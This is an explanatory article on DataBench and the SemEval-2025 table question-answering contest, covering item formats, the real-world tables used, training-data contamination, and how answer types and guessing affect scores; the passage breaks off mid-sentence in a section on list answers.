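# Evaluating language-model question answering over real-world tables: what DataBench-style benchmarks measure and what they miss

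## What it means to question a table, and how DataBench tests it

Table question answering means answering a question in ordinary language from the contents of a table, as people do when they look for the last train in a timetable. In recent years researchers have mostly used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task. They measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. DataBench, a benchmark published in 2024, has about 1,300 questions and 65 public tables, from a list of billionaires to San Francisco police reports. A contest in 2025 added 15 tables and 522 questions.

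Pasupat and Liang (2015) defined the task formally in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. Given a table *t* and a question *x*, a system must return a list of values *y* that answers *x* according to *t*. Their example is a table of the Summer Olympics with columns for the year, city, country and number of participating nations. One question is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" Greece appears in the country column for 1896 and 2004, so the answer is 2004. Their only restriction on questions is that a person must be able to answer them from the table alone.

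Despite that restriction, DataBench tests some knowledge of the world. Zhou, Ma and colleagues' survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) highlights a DataBench question that asks for the total number of basketball rebounds in which the ball did not change possession. Answering it requires knowing that OREB, a column heading in the table, stands for offensive rebounds, and that an offensive rebound leaves the ball with the same team. The contest rules on the SemEval task page forbid external data, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned about basketball in training.

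An article on the Olympics may well contain a sentence that gives the year of the last Games in Greece, and a system can answer a question about that year by finding the sentence. When the question is about a table, the answer often isn't in the table and has to be worked out. Another of Pasupat and Liang's questions is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year. The answer is 24 minus 14, or 10, which appears in none of the cells they print. The system has to pick the right rows and column, then subtract.

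The more closely related task is text-to-SQL, which translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) defines it as turning a question *N* into a query *Q* that yields the correct answer when run on a database of tables and columns. The database may hold many tables, so the system may have to find the relevant ones before writing a query. It must also match the words of the question to the columns. DataBench supplies the table and judges only the answer, however the system produced it. The two tasks still overlap, because a system may write SQL to reach its answer, and Zhou and colleagues include text-to-SQL collections in their survey for that reason.

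### One item, field by field

The first table in DataBench is the Forbes list of billionaires, with 2,668 rows and 17 columns. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, shows what the columns hold: rank, name, age, wealth, country, whether the person is self-made, gender and so on, down to two columns of biographical prose. Suppose someone asks how many of the people on the list are women. As a benchmark item, that question would look like this:

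| Field | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| question | How many of the people on the list are women? |
| dataset | 001_Forbes, the name of the table |
| answer | the count over all 2,668 rows |
| type | number |
| columns_used | gender |
| column_types | category |
| sample_answer | 2, the count over the first twenty rows |

A system strictly needs only the question and the name of the table. The "answer" field holds the gold answer, the stored value that a program uses to mark the response. Together, the gold answers make up the answer key. The type is the form the answer must take, and DataBench allows five: boolean (true or false), category (a label such as a name or a country), number, list of categories and list of numbers.

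The two column fields are diagnostic, letting researchers compare, for example, questions that need one column with questions that need several. They are not always exact. *Question Answering over Tabular Data with DataBench* (Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample question asking for the class of the oldest passenger on a ship. It lists the columns used as name and age, although the question can't be answered without the class column.

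The last field, "sample_answer", exists because every table comes in two sizes. Hugging Face's *DataBench* page, the benchmark's official home, supplies the full table in one file and a twenty-row version in another, and "sample_answer" is the gold answer for the short version. The answers for the two versions can differ. For example, the first twenty rows of the Forbes list include two women, Françoise Bettencourt Meyers and Alice Walton, but Julia Koch and MacKenzie Scott appear within the next dozen rows, so the number of women is two in the short table and at least four in the full one. The short tables and their answers are called DataBench Lite.

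In the contest, most of these fields were missing. Site, Erdemir and Eryiğit (2025) report in *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8* that the test items gave only the question and the name of the table, so a system had to work out whether to return a number, a label or a list. In that respect the contest was a little harder than the 2024 experiments, where the researchers added an instruction such as "Answer true or false" to each prompt.

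### Two ways to answer, and one number

The direct method, in-prompt reading, is to put the whole table into the prompt as text, add the question, and have the model write the answer. Osés Grijalba and colleagues, who call this zero-shot in-context learning, wrote out each table with commas between the values. They told the model to reply in a fixed format with two fields, the answer and the columns it had used, and in one variant a third field for an explanation. The model does the selecting, counting and adding itself. This method suits questions that depend on meaning. *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Evkarpidi and Tutubalina, 2025), which describes a system that used both methods, gives the example of counting the male participants in a competition when the table lists only their names. A language model can guess sex from a first name fairly well, which a short program cannot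 do. Table size limits the method. The San Francisco police table has 713,107 rows and 35 columns, or about 25 million cells, far more than the models of 2024 could take in one prompt.

The other way is code generation. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on the table, and the output is the answer. In the 2024 experiments, the prompt was an unfinished function in the programming language Python that contained the question and the column names but none of the rows. The model had to supply the missing line using pandas, a Python library for handling tables. For the question about women on the Forbes list, a line such as `(df["gender"] == "F").sum()` would work. The calculation is then exact and the size of the table hardly matters, but the model has not been given the rows. If it wrote "female" where the column has "F", the program would run without an error and return 0. Evkarpidi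 and Tutubalina describe the same problem with a question about customers from Japan, in a table that spells the country "japan". Teams therefore usually supply a table schema, which is a summary of the table. Site and colleagues' schema gives each column's name and data type, up to five sample values and the number of distinct values. When a program crashed, their system also sent the faulty code and the error message back to the model for repair. This helps with crashes, but not with programs that run without an error and return a wrong answer.

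However the answer is produced, a scoring program compares it with the gold answer and marks it right or wrong. Accuracy is the number of responses marked right divided by the number of questions. Each of the 522 contest questions is worth about 0.19 percentage points. There is no partial credit, so a list with one wrong member scores the same as a completely wrong answer.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how a system reached its answer. In one run of in-prompt reading in the 2024 experiments, the version of ChatGPT that Osés Grijalba and colleagues tested named the wrong columns for 31.6% of the questions, but still answered about a third of those questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were presumably lucky guesses at true-or-false questions, and in other cases the model may have used the right column and misreported it.

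### Where the benchmark came from

For years, researchers took their tables from Wikipedia. Pasupat and Liang released WikiTableQuestions, a collection of 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers wrote trivia questions about a table, other workers answered them, and the researchers kept a question only if at least two workers agreed on the answer, which removed roughly three in ten. Two years later, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) of Salesforce released WikiSQL with *Seq2SQL*. It has 80,654 questions on 24,241 Wikipedia tables, and each question is paired with an SQL query. Crowd workers produced these questions by rewording template sentences, according to *TAPAS* (2020), a paper on an earlier kind of table-reading model, so the questions didn't come from people who wanted the answers. Open-WikiTable, from 2023, also used Wikipedia.

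Osés Grijalba and colleagues, from the University of Jaén, Cardiff University and the Spanish data-analytics company Graphext, created DataBench because they found Wikipedia tables too small and tidy, with too few kinds of data. Their complaint about size is hard to dispute, since the tables in Open-WikiTable's evaluation set average 18 rows and 6 columns. Calling the tables tidy is a little unfair, because Pasupat and Liang had emphasized cells that combine two pieces of information, such as "Beijing, China" and "200 km".

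Graphext also helped shape the questions by giving the researchers a view of what people often ask of tables like these. The researchers then extended that core by hand until every table had twenty questions, four for each of the five answer types. They chose the even split, which makes the types easier to compare but doesn't indicate how often people ask for a list of numbers rather than a yes or no.

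SemEval is a yearly workshop that organises shared tasks, in which research teams run their systems on the same hidden test questions. *SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues, 2025) describes the DataBench task, which was open to any kind of system. From September 2024 to early January 2025, teams could practise on the original 65 tables, submit as often as they liked and see their scores. (The overview gives the split as 40 tables for training and 15 for development, which does not add up to 65; the released files have 49 and 16.) On 9 January the organisers released the questions on 15 new tables, without answers. Teams could submit up to three times before the end of the month, with no public ranking to guide them. Subtask A used the full tables, and Subtask B used versions with at most twenty rows.

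In all, 106 teams submitted valid results, and 35 went on to write papers. The final ranking includes only the 51 teams, fewer than half, that also filled in a form describing their system. Teams with poor results had little reason to fill in the form, so averages over the ranked systems may overstate how well the teams did overall. Of the 51, 35 used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 16 used a proprietary one.

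The format is easy to copy, and the same researchers have already done so in Spanish. The *Spa-DataBench* (2025) entry on ODESIA, a portal at the Spanish university UNED, lists ten tables from opinion surveys, with 200 questions and the same answer types. Here, "DataBench-style" means a benchmark with many unrelated public tables, short factual questions, answers of a fixed type, and marking by a program. Much of what people do with tables falls outside that description. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, table question answering also includes finding the right table in a large collection before answering, reading tables that exist only as images, handling tables with several levels of headings, and answering questions that call for a paragraph of analysis.

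Osés Grijalba and colleagues, who organised the contest, conclude that existing models can answer questions of this type reliably if people tailor the models to the task. They also write that the questions are short and factual, "by no means comprehensive", and that the test set is too small to represent tabular data in general. Someone choosing a system for a company's sales records or a city's police reports is likely to see the score without these qualifications. What can that person infer from a high score?

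## Which tables the benchmark uses and how real they are

How well a benchmark score predicts a model's performance on someone's own tables depends partly on how closely the benchmark's tables resemble them. Osés Grijalba and colleagues call the 65 original tables "real-world datasets", which can mean four things. The data may come from a real source, so that each row records an actual person, sale or flight. The tables may be as large as the ones people handle at work. They may have realistic defects, such as missing values and cryptic headings. Or the questions may be ones people typically ask in their jobs. A table can be real in one sense and not in others. For example, a shopkeeper's neat list of 40 novels is real data, but it is neither large nor messy.

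### Where the tables come from

DataBench covers five domains:

| Domain | Tables | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 26 | 1,156,538 | 534 |
| Social networks and surveys | 16 | 1,189,476 | 508 |
| Travel and locations | 10 | 427,151 | 273 |
| Health | 7 | 98,032 | 123 |
| Sports and entertainment | 6 | 398,778 | 177 |
| Total | 65 | 3,269,975 | 1,615 |

The domain labels are loose. Business includes tables on Pokémon characters, wine quality and student performance, while health includes tables on tornadoes, aircraft accidents and zoo animals. Some business tables are close to office data, such as the one with 541,909 rows of online shop transactions. But because the domain is so mixed, a high business score is weaker evidence that a model can handle invoices and stock records than the label suggests.

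All the tables were already public. The paper names Kaggle, a site where people share data and compete to build predictive models, as the source of 36 of them. It credits five more to others, such as Spotify, but their links also lead to Kaggle. Of the other 24, six come from public bodies such as the US Census and Spain's statistics office, six from X, formerly Twitter, and 12 from various other sources, including Forbes, the property site Idealista and Graphext itself. Kaggle is also the named source of ten of the 15 contest tables. The other five include a list of contracts awarded by the World Bank and a catalogue of supermarket products from Open Food Facts.

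Most of these tables seem to record real people and events. One exception is the contest's table of IBM employees, which is fictional sample data that IBM's data scientists created. The origin of some others is unclear. Two of the original employee tables each have 14,999 rows and 11 columns, so they may be versions of one file. The Hugging Face page lists the source of one as "Kaggle(modified)" without explaining the change.

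### How large they are

DataBench's tables are far closer in size to office data than those in earlier Wikipedia collections. They average about 50,000 rows and 25 columns, while the tables in Open-WikiTable's evaluation set average 18 rows and 6 columns. That evaluation set has 41,028 rows in total, and DataBench has almost 80 times as many.

The averages are misleading, because a few huge tables dominate them. Five of the 65 hold about 62% of all the rows: San Francisco police reports, online shop transactions, migration within the United States, Olympic athletes and Spanish salaries. The contest tables are even more lopsided. World Bank contracts and the sales of a coffee shop make up about 89% of the rows, and the supermarket catalogue has 204 of the 391 columns. Medians give a better idea of a typical table:

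| | 65 original tables | 15 contest tables |
|---|---|---|
| Median rows | 9,429 | 1,338 |
| Median columns | 20 | 10 |
| Most rows in one table | 713,107 | 239,461 |
| Most columns in one table | 123 | 204 |

The tables behind the contest scores are mostly much smaller than the ones DataBench is known for. Six of the 15 have fewer than 1,000 rows, and the smallest, a bookshop's inventory, has 40. When Osés Grijalba and colleagues criticized Wikipedia tables, they pointed out that some real datasets have millions of rows and potentially thousands of columns. Even the largest contest tables are modest by that standard. Several were probably cut from larger files, since they have round sizes such as 100,000 taxi trips, 100,000 calls to New York's city services and 50,000 used cars.

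The largest tables have little effect on the score. Each original table has twenty questions, so the five largest account for only 100 of the 1,300, and a system that failed all 100 could still score 92.3%. The 33 smallest tables have just over half the questions but under 3% of the rows. The contest questions average about 35 per table. If the two largest contest tables each have about that many, together they account for roughly 13% of the score, though they contain 89% of the rows.

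DataBench differs less from Wikipedia tables in the kinds of data it contains. Of its 1,615 columns, 788 hold numbers and 548 hold categories, together 83% of the total. Another 112 hold lists of categories, with several labels in a single cell, such as the hashtags in a tweet. Dates fill 50 columns, longer text 46 and web addresses 31. Osés Grijalba and colleagues complained that the Wikipedia evaluation set had no boolean columns, lists of numbers or lists of web addresses, but DataBench has only 18, 14 and 8 of these respectively, or 2.5% of its columns.

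### How messy they are

Osés Grijalba and colleagues write that they kept the tables in their original form, including any noise and redundancy, because real data is rarely clean. The downloadable files, described on Hugging Face as "processed data", are tidier than this implies. The researchers used Lector to convert each column to the smallest data type that fits it, so a user can tell from the type whether a column of whole numbers has gaps or negative values. They also tagged every column with a type such as number, category or date. Someone who exports a file from an accounting system usually has to work out the column types themselves, including whether the dates are stored as dates or as text.

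*LLM Ensemble Methods for QA over Tabular Data* (Bujnowski, Dryjanski and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Samsung's research institute in Poland entered in the contest and the trouble its team had with the tables. Emojis in the headings and cells interfered with the code the models wrote, so the team removed them from the headings, along with HTML tags and extra spaces. Lists and dictionaries had turned into plain strings, so a program looking for one item in a list found a single long piece of text. The team tried to read each string as a Python value, then as JSON (a common format for structured data), and finally repaired missing quotation marks and surplus brackets. Some of these problems were avoidable, because the team had loaded the tables with a function for CSV files, which are plain text and store no column types.

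They also found columns that mixed different kinds of values and headings that were hard to interpret. In the contest's table on advertising categories, the "Parent" column has numbers such as 483 alongside codes such as SPSHQ5. In the table on college admissions, the heading "LOR" stands for letter of recommendation.

These problems are real, but a cleaning routine or a good guess deals with most of them. Company data has defects that are harder to fix. Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, describe data from customers of SAP, the business-software company where they work. The material number 1000023 may be a turbine at one company and a cardboard box at another. A "Quantity" column may mix pieces, tons and hours, so adding it up gives a meaningless number. A missing value may appear as "00000000", which a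 program will happily treat as data. In each case the cell is perfectly readable, and the information needed to interpret it may be in a different table or in nobody's files at all. People who publish a table on Kaggle want strangers to be able to use it, so they have a reason to remove exactly this kind of obscurity. (Defects of this sort can also change the right answer to a question, which is a separate problem for the answer key.)

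### Whether people would ask these questions

Only some of the questions came from Graphext's experience, and the researchers don't report how many, so readers can't compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the rest.

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) classified the questions in 15 other collections for table analysis, using a language model checked against expert judgments. Many questions relied on knowledge that an ordinary user would lack, such as an order number or the exact name of a column. Few had only one reasonable interpretation. The paper's example of a natural question is "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?", which doesn't specify the years or define summer. In real use, an assistant has to choose a sensible interpretation or ask the user. A benchmark with one stored answer per question rewards a lucky guess and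 can't credit a good clarifying question.

DataBench was not among the 15, but it has some questions of the same kind. One asks for the four most frequent terms in the "Clusters II" column of a table of Hacker News posts. An analyst with the file open might ask that, but not a manager who wants to know what programmers are talking about. The complaint about insider knowledge is weaker against DataBench, though, than against the benchmarks Gomm and colleagues mainly had in mind, where the system must first find the right table. DataBench supplies the table, and people often do look at a spreadsheet before asking about it.

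### Tables that a model may have seen before

Using famous public tables also risks contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test material in training. Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include tables saved as CSV files. Thousands of beginners have practised on the Titanic passenger list, for example, and a model trained on copies of it could answer some questions about the passengers from memory, regardless of the table in the prompt.

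In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this kind of memory in four ways. They asked each model to continue a file from its opening rows, to continue it from a random point, to restore a distinctive value they had removed, such as a name, and to produce only the beginning of the next row. In a passenger list, nobody can deduce a name from the rows before it, so a model that consistently gets such details right must have seen the file.

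Both models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular tables in the study. The study also found evidence that they had memorised later rows in four of the six, including the Titanic and a diabetes table. They showed no sign of having memorised five tables that were newer or harder to obtain. DataBench contains the Titanic and what appears to be the same diabetes table. Its wine-quality table is not the wine table that Bordt and colleagues tested.

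Models scored higher on some tables because they had memorised them. The researchers gave the models twenty examples and asked them to predict a hidden column, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. GPT-4 predicted survival correctly for 96% of the passengers, but for only 82% after the researchers disguised the names and changed digits that didn't matter to the prediction. On the diabetes table, its accuracy fell only from 74% to 73%, so memorising a table doesn't always inflate the score.

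Later studies extended the finding to other models, although they disagree about some tables. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) reports results for six open-weight models on eight public tables, using multiple-choice questions in which a model had to fill in missing cells or pick the one genuine row out of five. All six models showed signs of contamination on the Titanic table and none on the diabetes table, and the signs were generally stronger in larger models. The threshold was low, because a model counted as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing on the real table, and knowing which values are common in a column could be enough to do that. The team also didn't measure how much contamination adds to a benchmark score. Their "credit" table covers credit card defaults and is not the German loan table in DataBench.

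Gorla and Puduppully (2026) had better evidence in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, because they could search the training data. They studied Tabula-8B, a language model further trained on about four million tables. It predicted the types of Pokémon characters with 99% accuracy. A comparison model without that training got 98 of the characters wrong, and all 98 were in Tabula-8B's training data with the correct type. Gorla and Puduppully recommend assuming that widely copied data, such as files from Kaggle competitions, is contaminated unless there is evidence to the contrary. That would rule out at least the Titanic and taxi tables in DataBench, and arguably many of its other Kaggle files. There is already a hint of contamination in one of those other files, since *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o could supply the column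 names of what seems to be DataBench's heart-failure table.

None of these experiments used DataBench's questions. Memory is especially useful when a model has to predict a hidden value, because the value isn't in the prompt. In table question answering, by contrast, the table contains the information needed for most answers. Memory could still supply well-known facts, such as who tops the Forbes list, or often-quoted statistics, such as the share of Titanic passengers who survived, and it could improve a guess on a true-or-false question. It is very unlikely to supply the number of San Francisco police reports that meet three conditions, or an average over half a million shop transactions.

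Memorization can also help a model write code. A model that had memorized how the Forbes list records gender could write a working filter without seeing any rows. The program would still do the counting, but the model couldn't have this advantage with a company's own file.

Memorised data can also lead a model to a wrong answer. DataBench's Titanic table has 887 passengers and Kaggle's training file has 891, so a model that recalled the Kaggle figure would get the count wrong. Models may be more likely to have memorised the twenty-row tables, since the original ones are the first twenty rows of the full tables, and the open-weight models that Bordt and colleagues tested had usually memorised only the opening rows. Remembering those rows adds little when they are already in the prompt.

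For models trained since 2024, the published answers may be a bigger problem than the tables. DataBench's 1,300 questions are on Hugging Face with their gold answers, and a model that has seen them could give even the averages and counts from memory. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a way to detect this by replacing facts in a database with false ones and asking questions about them. A model that relies on memory instead of the table gives the old answer. The paper points out that ordinary accuracy on questions about real people and places may mix recall with reading the table.

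### From real tables to performance at work

Someone who treats a high DataBench score as a forecast for their own office is relying on five premises:

1. The benchmark's tables contain real data.
2. The tables at work are similar in size, content and defects.
3. The questions at work are similar too.
4. The system has no more prior knowledge of the benchmark's tables than of the tables at work.
5. Accuracy on one collection of tables carries over to another.

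The data is mostly real, but how closely it resembles an organization's own tables has to be judged case by case. A small charity with a membership list of 1,500 rows may find the contest tables a good match, but a manufacturer probably won't. *BenchPress* (2025), a paper on building text-to-SQL benchmarks, describes an Intel data warehouse with measurements from millions of devices, in which many fields are partly or entirely empty. Companies also tend to spread their information over many linked tables, while each DataBench question concerns only one.

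A benchmark's tables may be in a model's training data, but a company's private records are unlikely to be. If familiarity with the tables makes a difference, the benchmark score will usually overestimate how well the model would do on private records. This bias is probably small for systems that write code and larger for those that read the table directly, but none of the studies above measured it for question answering.

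A benchmark score may be too optimistic, and it may also fail to identify the better of two systems. Kim and colleagues compared seven prediction methods on public benchmarks and on 557 tasks from SAP's internal data, and the rankings changed. Leading methods on the public data did worse on the company data than a random forest, a much older technique, with its default settings. ConTextTab did particularly well on the company data, but Schambach helped to develop it, and outsiders can't check the result because the data is private. *Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) found that language models also did worse on a benchmark of company data than on comparable public data.

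Both studies concern other tasks, prediction and data integration, and the language models of 2024 are now old. The studies make it risky to assume that a DataBench ranking will hold inside a company, but they don't show that it won't. For more direct evidence, the buyer can copy DataBench's method by taking a few of the company's own tables, writing twenty questions about each, working out the answers by hand, and seeing which system gets more right.

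## The five answer types and what each one tests

DataBench has four questions per table for each of five answer types: boolean, category (a single label), number, list of categories and list of numbers. Only booleans have a fixed set of valid answers. Every other answer is either a value in the table or a statistic calculated from it. Osés Grijalba and colleagues separated the types to see where a model goes wrong, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

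### One small table, five questions

Here is an invented list of six passengers:

| Name | Age | Class | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62 | first | 80.00 |
| Ben | 24 | third | 10.20 |
| Carla | 30 | second | 30.25 |
| Dev | 41 | second | 30.25 |
| Elsa | 35 | first | 95.00 |
| Finn | 19 | third | 10.20 |

The DataBench paper illustrates the types with questions about a similar table. With the names changed, they look like this, where `df` stands for the table:

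| Type | Question | A line of pandas that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Is Ben the oldest passenger? | `df.loc[df["Age"].idxmax(), "Name"] == "Ben"` | false |
| Category | What is the class of the oldest passenger? | `df.loc[df["Age"].idxmax(), "Class"]` | first |
| Number | What is the lowest fare? | `df["Fare"].min()` | 10.2 |
| List of categories | Who are the passengers under 30? | `df.loc[df["Age"] < 30, "Name"].to_list()` | Ben, Finn |
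| List of numbers | What fares did passengers under 30 pay? | `df.loc[df["Age"] < 30, "Fare"].to_list()` | 10.2, 10.2 |

The boolean line finds the row with the highest age and checks whether the name is "Ben". The category line finds the same row but returns the class. The number line aggregates a whole column into one figure. Both list lines filter the rows by age and return one column from the remaining rows.

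Other questions, such as "Which classes did people travel in?", require removing duplicates, with `df["Class"].drop_duplicates().to_list()`. "Who paid the two highest fares?" requires ranking, with `df.nlargest(2, "Fare")["Name"].to_list()`. To answer a real DataBench question about which three countries have the most billionaires, a program has to count the billionaires in each country, rank the counts, and return only the names of the top three countries.

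That question appears in a paper on a system that writes and compares several programs per question. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes DataBench as mostly counting, filtering, aggregating, ranking and comparing values with a threshold. Correlation and machine learning are largely absent.

A model can filter the right rows and still return the wrong kind of object if its line of code lacks the right ending. Bujnowski and colleagues, the Samsung team, list endings that their models' code often lacked, including `.to_list()`, which turns a column into a list; `.any()`, which reduces many true-or-false values to one; and `.item()`, which takes a single value out of its container.

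### What the type leaves open

Answer types are easy to confuse with column types because they share the same names. A column of type "list of categories" has several labels in each cell, but an answer of that type may come from a column with one label per cell, as the names of the young passengers do. Very few of DataBench's columns are boolean, but a fifth of its original questions have boolean answers, most of which come from comparing names, dates or numbers.

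The answer type is also a poor guide to how much work a question takes. "Did first-class passengers pay, on average, more than five times as much as third-class passengers?" is a boolean question that needs two filters, two averages, a multiplication and a comparison. "What is the lowest fare?" needs one operation. A model may score low on a type because of the form of the answer or because the questions of that type are harder.

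### A reversal between 2024 and 2025

Booleans were among ChatGPT's worst answer types when it wrote code in the 2024 experiments, but a year later they were the easiest type in the contest. The table below also includes GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. *TableReasoner* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that won the contest, tested it with code.

| Answer type | ChatGPT with code, 2024 | Average of 2025 submissions | GPT-4o with code, 2025 |
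|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 52.7% | 63.90% | 96.90% |
| Category | 73.3% | 52.85% | 76.92%* |
| Number | 75.9% | 56.42% | 83.97% |
| List of categories | 56.7% | 46.93% | 79.17% |
| List of numbers | 56.5% | 50.56% | 83.78%* |

*These two labels may be the wrong way round, as explained below.*

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the 2024 figures come from the original questions on twenty-row tables, while the other two columns come from the contest questions on full tables. The average of submissions is so far below GPT-4o's score because it also includes systems that barely worked.

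Osés Grijalba and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak boolean results of 2024. One is that the code is harder to write, because a program that checks whether an average exceeds some value has to calculate the average and then compare it. This is true but can't explain much of the weakness. Suppose ChatGPT had got the underlying calculation right as often as it did for numbers, 75.9% of the time, and its wrong calculations had still led to the correct boolean half the time. It would have scored about 88%, and one extra comparison is unlikely to explain a 35-point shortfall from that.

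Their other suggestion draws on an earlier finding that larger models were generally less truthful. Their results do look a little like that. The 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, an open-weight model, wrote boolean programs that failed to run 29.8% of the time, but it still scored 53.4%. If failures counted as wrong, about 76% of its programs that ran gave the right answer, compared with about 56% for ChatGPT, which had only 6.1% failures. But the earlier finding was about models repeating common misconceptions, which are not a likely source of error when the question is, for example, who the oldest passenger in a table is. CodeLlama's programs may also have run mainly on the easier questions. A fault in the prompt, the marking or the gold answers would also fit the numbers.

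The change of questions probably explains part of the reversal. In *LyS at SemEval 2025 Task 8*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight code-writing models on 320 of the original questions, 64 of each type, and ran each model on both sizes of table. Booleans scored lower than either categories or numbers in seven of the eight runs. But on the contest questions, booleans were the highest-scoring type for eight of the nine models that Xiong and colleagues tested with code on full tables.

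One model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, appears in both papers. It scores about the same on number questions (75.0% on the original questions and 76.3% on the contest questions), but its boolean score is 81.3% in one paper and 93.0% in the other. The two teams used different prompts, and 64 questions is a small sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

More recently, Picariello and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 open-weight model, on 400 DataBench questions, five from each of the 80 tables. Their method raised its accuracy from 70% to 85%, but they also report that booleans were "among the hardest types". They give no scores by type, so the size of the difference is unclear, and 325 of the 400 questions came from the original 65 tables, where booleans had already been hard. Still, the contest results don't show that models have mastered true-or-false questions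 about tables in general.

### Two counts that disagree

The contest overview by Osés Grijalba and colleagues gives the number of test questions of each type: 129 booleans, 74 categories, 156 numbers, 72 lists of categories and 91 lists of numbers. Most of the percentages in *TableReasoner* imply 91 categories and 74 lists of numbers instead. For example, GPT-4o's 76.92% for categories is 70 correct answers out of 91, and no whole number out of 74 gives that percentage. Its 83.78% for lists of numbers is 62 out of 74.

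The overview's figures are internally consistent. Weighting its averages by its counts gives 55.43%, exactly the overall figure it prints, while swapping the two counts gives 55.51%. This doesn't prove the overview is correct, because a mistake that swapped both the counts and the averages would leave the total unchanged. *TableReasoner* is inconsistent. In its results for in-prompt reading, only the row for the small model Llama3.1-8B fits the overview's counts, most likely because most of its rows have the two labels swapped.

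The scores are mixed evidence on whether these two labels were swapped. As printed, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reading twenty-row tables, did far better on lists of numbers (31.08%) than on single categories (13.19%). The reverse would make more sense. But GPT-4o's printed scores, 59.34% for categories and 44.59% for lists of numbers, look plausible. Until someone checks the labels against the answer key, it is safer not to draw conclusions from the difference between these two types in *TableReasoner*. The figures for booleans, numbers and lists of categories are unaffected.

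The mix of types also affects the total score. The original benchmark had equal numbers of each type, so the two list types made up 40% of the questions. In the contest, lists fell to 31% and booleans rose from 20% to 25%, so a system that got every list wrong could still have scored 68.8%. If the five types had counted equally, GPT-4o's score would have been about 84.2% instead of 85.4%.

### What a correct true-or-false answer is worth

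*MRT at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025), a paper by another contest team, explains its good boolean results by pointing out that only two answers are possible. A system that tosses a coin will get about half of them right. Examiners have long adjusted for this with a correction for guessing. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy *a* will then be

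*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

GPT-4o scored 84.50% on booleans when it read the full tables in its prompt. If chance is 50%, correcting for guessing lowers that score to (0.845 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 69%. *MRT at SemEval-2025 Task 8* reports that its combined system scored 84.4% on booleans and 83.6% on numbers. The two scores are close, but the same correction lowers the boolean score to 68.8%, while blind guessing adds little to a score on numbers.

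The formula assumes that a system either finds the correct answer or guesses at random. A model that uses the wrong column does neither, nor does a program that crashes. The correction therefore makes little sense for the average of all the contest submissions. It would lower the boolean score from 63.90% to 27.8% and make booleans look like the hardest type, but many of the lost points probably came from systems that returned nothing usable. Guessing can also earn points on category questions. If a table has three ticket classes, a random choice is right a third of the time.

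Chance may not be 50% either. If 60% of the gold answers are "true", a system that always answers "true" scores 60%. (Tossing a fair coin still scores 50%, whatever the balance, so the problem arises only when a system's guesses lean towards the commoner answer.) The contest overview gives the number of boolean questions but not how many are true. The table shows how much this could matter:

| Result on booleans | Accuracy | Corrected, chance 50% | Corrected, chance 60% | Corrected, chance 70% |
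|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in-prompt reading of full tables | 84.5% | 69.0% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o with code, full tables | 96.9% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% |

The boolean score with code is too high to be explained by any plausible balance of true and false answers. The score for in-prompt reading isn't, and it is also suspicious because Xiong and colleagues had to cut off tables that were too long for the prompt. Of the 522 questions, 166 concern five tables that average 1.5 million cells. GPT-4o accordingly got only 26.92% of the number questions and 28.57% of the category questions right, as labelled. If it had known the answers to the boolean questions about as often as it knew the numbers, and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored about 63%. To reach 84.5%, it would have had to guess right 79% of the time.

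Several things could make guessing that easy. One answer may be more common than the other. Common sense may suggest the answer to some questions, such as whether any hotel guest gave a top rating. A question about whether something occurs needs only one example, which may be in the part of the table that the model saw. Or the boolean questions may have been simpler than the number questions. One way to find out would be to ask the same questions without any table. If a model still scored 75% or 80%, most of its boolean score would not be evidence that it can read tables.

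The balance of true and false answers matters even when a model isn't guessing blindly, because models can lean towards one answer. On *SocietyBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting social events, six models averaged 76.1 points on events that didn't happen and 60.3 on events that did. With the same scores on each kind of event, they would average 71.4 if 70% of the events hadn't happened and 65.0 if 70% had. *SocietyBench* includes nearly equal numbers of each for this reason. Whether models lean the same way on tables is unknown, but anyone writing boolean questions for their own tables can avoid the problem by making the answer true for half of them.

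### Why lists go wrong

Lists of categories had the lowest average in the contest, and list questions had been hard for every model in 2024. Part of the reason is that there is no partial credit, so every member has to be right. A model that reads each member from the prompt correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get a five-member list entirely right 77% of the time and a ten-member list 60% of the time. Consistent with this, GPT-4o answered 52.56% of number questions correctly when given complete twenty-row tables in the prompt, but only 25.00% of questions asking for a list of categories.

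A program doesn't slip on individual members in this way. It applies one rule to every row, so the list tends to be right or wrong as a whole. But a list requires more decisions about what the question means, and a single wrong one is enough. The passenger table shows three of them:

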